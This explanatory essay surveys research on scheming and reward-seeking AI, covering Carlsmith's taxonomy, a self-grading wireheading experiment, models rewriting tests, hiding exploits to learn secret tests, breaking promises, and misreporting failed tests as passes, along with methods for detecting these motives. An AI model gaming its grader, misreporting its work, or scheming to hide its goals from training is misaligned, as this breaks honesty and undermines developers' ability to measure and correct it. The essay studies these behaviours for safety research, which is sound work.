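In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sorts models by why they do well in training and compares them to engineers at a widget company. He also imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. The last column of the table extends that example to a case where the rewards change.

| Kind of model | Engineer who resembles it | What it does if silver coins start to earn the reward |
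|---|---|---|
| Wants what training rewarded | Tries to make the widget the company asked for | Goes on collecting gold coins |
| Has a misgeneralized goal, such as gold things in general | Tries to make a slightly different widget, which happens to get good reviews | Goes on collecting anything gold |
| Seeks reward for its own sake | Wants good reviews | Switches to silver |
| Seeks reward to gain power later (a "schemer") | Wants good reviews for what they lead to, such as a raise | Switches to silver while a high score still helps it gain power |

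A schemer might reason that training will alter its goals if it scores badly, so it scores well to keep those goals until it can pursue them freely. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no case where this had arisen naturally, but he put the chance that ordinary training would produce a schemer at about 25% if the model was somewhat more capable than people, pursued goals coherently and understood its situation.

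Someone who drinks diet cola because she likes sweetness resembles a model with a misgeneralized goal, while someone who drinks it for her own reward signal resembles a reward-seeker. No diet cola drinker resembles a schemer, because people don't drink it to keep their goals from being changed.

Carlsmith's human example of misgeneralization is the condom, but he finds little scheming in human evolution. Hardly anyone has as many children as possible as a strategy for giving their values more power later. For a human parallel to scheming, he has to imagine aliens who want people to value large families for their own sake. The aliens judge this only by birth rates, and will destroy the earth 300 years after discovering that people care about something else. People who cared about the distant future might then have many children without wanting them. Carlsmith thinks this could happen, though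 he expects people would find it hard to coordinate.

He also considers people shaped by much longer selection. They would presumably have more children, but they might want children for their own sake, want whatever selection favours, or want something else that a large family helps them get. We couldn't tell these motives apart from birth rates alone, just as we can't tell Carlsmith's classes of model apart from high scores in training.

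The differences matter because he considers schemers more dangerous than reward-seekers. He defines a reward-seeker as a model that wants reward within an *episode*, roughly the period over which training pushes it to care about the results of its actions. If AI systems could not seize power for at least six months and the episode is shorter than that, a reward-seeker has no reason to help them do it. It would even expose other AIs' plans if that raised its score. It also has no reason to hide its abilities on a task whose results people can check, whereas a schemer might hide them.

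This reassurance weakens as episodes get longer, and it depends on which part of the grading process the model cares about. One model might want its sensors to report good results, another might want a high rating from the program that judges it, and a third might want a number in a database to stay high. The third model could want lasting power to make sure nobody ever edits the number.

### Models that grade themselves

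Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models the most direct route to a score, by letting them set it. They first worked out when an agent gains by taking such a route. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that manipulating the measurement always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. The agent multiplies reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Manipulating every time is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly once and manipulating from then on is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so manipulation always wins by at least

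$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

If honest work can earn no more than 0.2, for instance, each honest attempt costs the agent at least 0.8.

They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and do single-digit arithmetic. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, an outside measure of the answer determined the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the condition of most interest, the model's grade was its reward.

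When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. Both quality scores are low partly because they measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary may be worded differently.

The gap between average grade and measured quality was about 0.92 for summaries when the grade set the reward, but only about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make inflation more attractive. However, the models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Control over the reward added about 0.37, and some of that may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades. Models also did not always abandon the task when they inflated their grades. Mistral did so in arithmetic but still got about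 75% of the answers right.

This counts as wireheading in the sense that the models produced their reward directly, but it doesn't show that they wanted reward. The training method makes any output more likely if it came before an unusually high reward, and the grade was part of the output. A model that happened to give itself a high grade became more likely to do it again, much as Olds's rat became more likely to return to the corner where it had received shocks. A model could learn this without knowing that its grade was its reward.

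Researchers could extend the experiment by telling the trained model that low grades now earn the most reward, then recording its first few answers. A model acting from habit would keep giving itself top marks, while a reward-seeker that believed the researchers would mark itself down. The models in the experiment may have been too small to make much use of such information, so a failure to switch would be weak evidence about larger models.

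### Why cheating does not reveal a motive

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that raise the measured reward and lower the quality that developers care about. Their survey covers needlessly long answers, flattery, and coding agents that rewrite the tests for their own code. Their definition does not cover why a model does these things.

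Suppose a coding model edits a test so that its faulty program passes. It may have a habit of editing tests after several failures, because training rewarded that. It may want to pass the task and see the edit as a way to do it. Or it may want a high score and edit the test because it expects a grader to look at the result. Only the third explanation involves reward-seeking, but the altered file is the same in all three cases.

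Cheating is common enough to affect what developers can learn about a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. METR also estimated the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was longer when successful cheats counted as successes than when they counted as failures.

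OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In August 2026 METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer. Reward-seeking predicts interest in a scorer, but anyone who wants to pass a test also has a reason to find out how it is marked.

Work at Anthropic suggests that a model can learn more from cheating than how to get reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for hacks could make it misbehave more broadly. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this. During training, developers tell the model to do what they would otherwise count as cheating, so that their instructions match what they reward.

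A desire for reward alone does not explain this well, because the hack earns the same score with or without the instruction. Perhaps a model learns to disobey when it is rewarded for disobeying, but not when it is rewarded for doing as it was told. That would fit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it.

Other evidence suggests some hacking is a fairly local habit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model on rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks whose flawed grading rewarded hacks. The coding training alone raised the original model's hack rate from 3% to 38% on a test that no honest program could pass. The models that had first learned the rules also learned to hack, even when given extra reward for following them.

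But the models that had learned the rules still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks, even though the prompts openly described a crude grading method. In one task, the grader counted phrases such as "grateful" in a thank-you note. A model that had learned to seek high scores everywhere should have used that information. These models seem to have learned something narrower, such as a habit of hacking when they write code, or a tendency to seek high scores only in coding.

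Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues looked for an internal state that precedes cheating in models in *Breaking Bad* (2026). They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in them, and called the difference in the models' internal activity between the two "task badness". They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding problems with contradictory tests. In runs where it cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the strength of its internal activity over the ten turns before the cheat. In runs without cheating, it rose by only about 0.2 percentage points.

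The researchers could also change this state. On one problem, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced Qwen's cheating rate from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. A larger subtraction eliminated cheating but also made the model report failed tests as passes. On another problem, adding task badness raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

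This fits a model that aims to pass the task and cheats after honest attempts fail. After 23 failures, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning included the line "We need to produce something that passes." However, failed tests are also bad for a model that seeks a high score, so the result doesn't rule out reward-seeking. The pattern was also less clear in GPT-OSS, where task badness was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

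### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test for the motive, researchers must separate what the grader rewards from what everyone else wants. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by changing models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, while in the other's the preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

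Let $p$ be how often the model uses double quotation marks when it believes that the grader wants them and the developer does not, and let $q$ be how often it uses them when it believes the reverse. Their measure of reward-seeking is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed the others wanted the same thing. Even a model trying to please its developer might therefore have followed the grader.

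The researchers put the information in training documents because models tend to disbelieve odd claims in a prompt or recognise them as a test. When they stated the conflict openly, one model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that. So a reward-seeker can pass a test for reward-seeking if it guesses what the testers want.

They applied the method to four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding problem, the later versions followed the grader more strongly when its requirements conflicted with those of users, leadership or an invented European law. When two of the others conflicted, the models' choices changed much less over training. The models had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

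Another experiment used honesty instead of quotation marks. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, and then use it. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while leadership insisted on honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
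|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than a record of cheating, because it shows the model's behaviour changing with its beliefs about the grader. A habit of breaking promises would not explain why the late version almost stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Neither would a wish to finish the task, since the task was the same in both cases. Obedience to the developer would have had the opposite effect, because leadership wanted the task finished whenever the grader wanted honesty.

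They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so at least the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than the cheats themselves. Khursheed and colleagues' smaller gpt-oss model showed less sign of this. How far learning to cheat leads to reward-seeking may depend on the model and how it was trained.

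Some evidence bears on whether models track how they are graded without being prompted to. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions searched for or read the grader in up to a third of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, the model could have used this representation either to try to pass the task or to seek reward.

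Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four kinds of problem it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Training on the documents might also change more than a model's beliefs. The upward trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short problems, and the versions of o3 had not had the safety training that developers normally add before release.

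Their definition of reward-seeking is also broad. It covers models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, so it groups Carlsmith's reward-seekers with his schemers.

### Tests that could separate the motives

In the earlier example of the coding model that edits its tests, researchers could change what the model believes will result from the edits. The table gives the behaviour expected under each motive on the first few attempts, before new rewards have time to form new habits.

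| What the model believes | Habit of editing tests | Wish to pass the tests | Wish for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited tests still show a pass but no longer raise the score | Edits them | Edits them | Stops |
| An unfamiliar exploit would make the tests pass and raise the score | Overlooks it | Uses it | Uses it |
| It can give itself full marks while the tests still fail | Ignores the offer | Ignores the offer | Takes the marks |

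Offering a model full marks while the tests fail is close to Turner's test of whether an agent prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Researchers would need to check that the model believed the offer, and the user would need to ask clearly for working code so that the model does not take the offer as an instruction. They would also have to repeat the test in different settings, since a model may seek reward when it writes code and ignore it in conversation.

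Carlsmith recommends what he calls honest tests, in which developers offer to reward bad behaviour and then do so. A reward-seeker should accept the offer, because it has nothing to gain by hiding what it wants. If the developers secretly plan to penalise the behaviour, a model that realises this will decline, and one that accepts may learn to be more careful.

Honest tests are less useful for finding schemers. A schemer may turn down full marks because accepting would reveal its goals and forfeit a chance of power later. A model that refuses full marks is probably not a simple reward-seeker, but it could still be a schemer. Developers could instead offer it computing power to use as it likes, in a setting they control, and watch what it does. But they don't know what a schemer wants, so they may offer something it has no use for, and it may also decide that it can get more by waiting.
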